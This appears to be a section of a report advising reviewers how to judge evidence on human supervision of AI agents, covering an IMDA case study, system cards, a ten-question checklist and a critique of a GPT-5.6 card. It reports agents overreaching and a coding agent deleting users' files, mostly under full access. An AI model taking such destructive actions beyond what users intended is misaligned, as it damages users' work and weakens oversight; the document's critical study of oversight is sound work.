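One of IMDA's case studies is an example of what a reviewer might receive. Dayos, a company that automates office work, built an agent for its own internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and someone audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix.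 The agent can't act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

It is good to ask whether human review is realistic, and many builders don't. But the published account gives no figure for how many of the agent's wrong proposals the engineers catch. The top tier is also questionable, because an engineer can reverse a password reset but can't take back what an impostor read while using the new password.

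### What laboratories disclose

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what they found. For an agent, the reviewer needs to work out whether each result is about the model or the people supervising it.

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", a claim about people that Passi and Singh quote as typical of the industry. They argue that control requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, having real means of directing it, and being able to step in before harm occurs. A test of the model can show that the agent pauses when it should, but not how people respond. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation before 95 of 100 dangerous actions. If people refuse 13.6% of those prompts, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they will stop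 about 13 of the 100 actions.

The results most relevant to agents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* concern overreach and damage to a user's existing work, and they also come from tests of the model.

Anthropic has published more about the people, but a buyer who reads only system cards could miss it. The experiment with 1,053 testers, the 97% approval rate and the share of sessions with checks bypassed all appeared in a product post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The post reports how often people caught unsafe commands, but not how often they refused safe ones. Anthropic's other published tests of auto mode's check measured a model rather than people.

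Google worked with the Singapore government on a case study about testing agents that operate a computer, and contributed it to Singapore's framework. IMDA lists it under technical controls, separately from the case studies on human accountability.

Laboratories also run trials with people to measure how much a model would help a malicious user. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic compared how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model. Such trials provide important evidence, but if a company mentions "studies with human participants", a reviewer should check whether the participants played the attacker or the supervisor.

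### Ten questions for a reviewer

| Question | Sign of a poor answer |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and how many from each group of users? | "Internal users" or "experts", with no numbers |
| Which version of the model, software and settings did they use? | A product name without a date, or settings stricter than the ones most customers have |
| Which harmful actions did the study cover, including rare ones? | No incidents in a few hundred sessions, offered as proof of safety |
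| What did participants have at stake, and what else were they doing? | People had nothing to do except look for mistakes |
| Did the researchers record what people did? | Satisfaction scores, or people's own reports that they read the prompts |
| How many harmless actions did people refuse? | A catch rate on its own |
| Who ran the study, and who could have stopped its publication? | The team selling the product wrote the tasks and scored the answers |
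| Which results were bad? | Every result favours the product |
| What did the builder change, and did new participants test the change? | A longer warning, or a promise about the next version |
| What will cause the builder to repeat the study, and who decides? | "We test regularly" |

Some details of a study matter more than others. If it doesn't report which version of the agent was tested and who took part, a reviewer can't tell what the results apply to. There is less reason to doubt a vendor's study of its own product if the vendor published the protocol before the test and released the materials afterwards. The FDA encourages something similar by inviting companies to submit draft protocols, so that someone with no stake in the product can object before any data are collected.

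A small builder may have good reasons for falling short on several of these questions. A company with five staff and 40 customers can't pay for 1,000 testers, but it can test how nine treasurers handle a forged invoice and write down what happens. A reviewer should value that more than a large survey on trust.

### The questions applied to one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* is a fair test of the checklist because it contained a relevant warning shortly before Codex users reported deleted files.

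OpenAI was open about bad results, disclosing that the model did worse than its predecessor on both overreach and damage to existing work. It could have hidden this by publishing only the combined score, which hadn't changed. The comparison with the previous model also shows that OpenAI repeats these tests, and it identifies the model by version. OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast rare harms, which is far more than most builders attempt. But these forecasts cover ChatGPT's replies, so they don't predict how often an agent will delete files.

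The scores cover only the model's behavior, so they don't show what anybody noticed, understood or stopped. The evidence on supervision therefore has no participants or stakes to assess, and no count of harmless actions refused. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own model. An outside laboratory could repeat the test for destroyed work, but forecasting from past ChatGPT conversations requires access that only OpenAI can give.

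The question about settings would probably have been the most valuable one to ask that week. OpenAI said the deletions happened most often when people had given the agent full access. To interpret "rarely" in the card, a buyer would have needed to know how many Codex users give it full access, and whether the tests did too. If one user in four did, as in Claude Code's bypassed sessions, the same error rate would have affected more unprotected computers and deleted many more files than if one in 100 did.

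OpenAI's planned response is also a poor answer to the question about changes. Revised instructions and stronger guidance on settings might work, but a reviewer should ask for evidence of which settings new users choose after reading the guidance.

The system card is decent evidence about the model and is candid about unwelcome results. A company buying Codex for 200 programmers would still need to find out how those programmers will set it up and what they will notice, and its own staff can answer that better than OpenAI can. The company could also ask for the contract terms that Passi and Singh recommend: access to the records of any incident, an independent review, and a clear procedure for reporting failures. Otherwise the programmer who pressed "approve" may become what they call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely.
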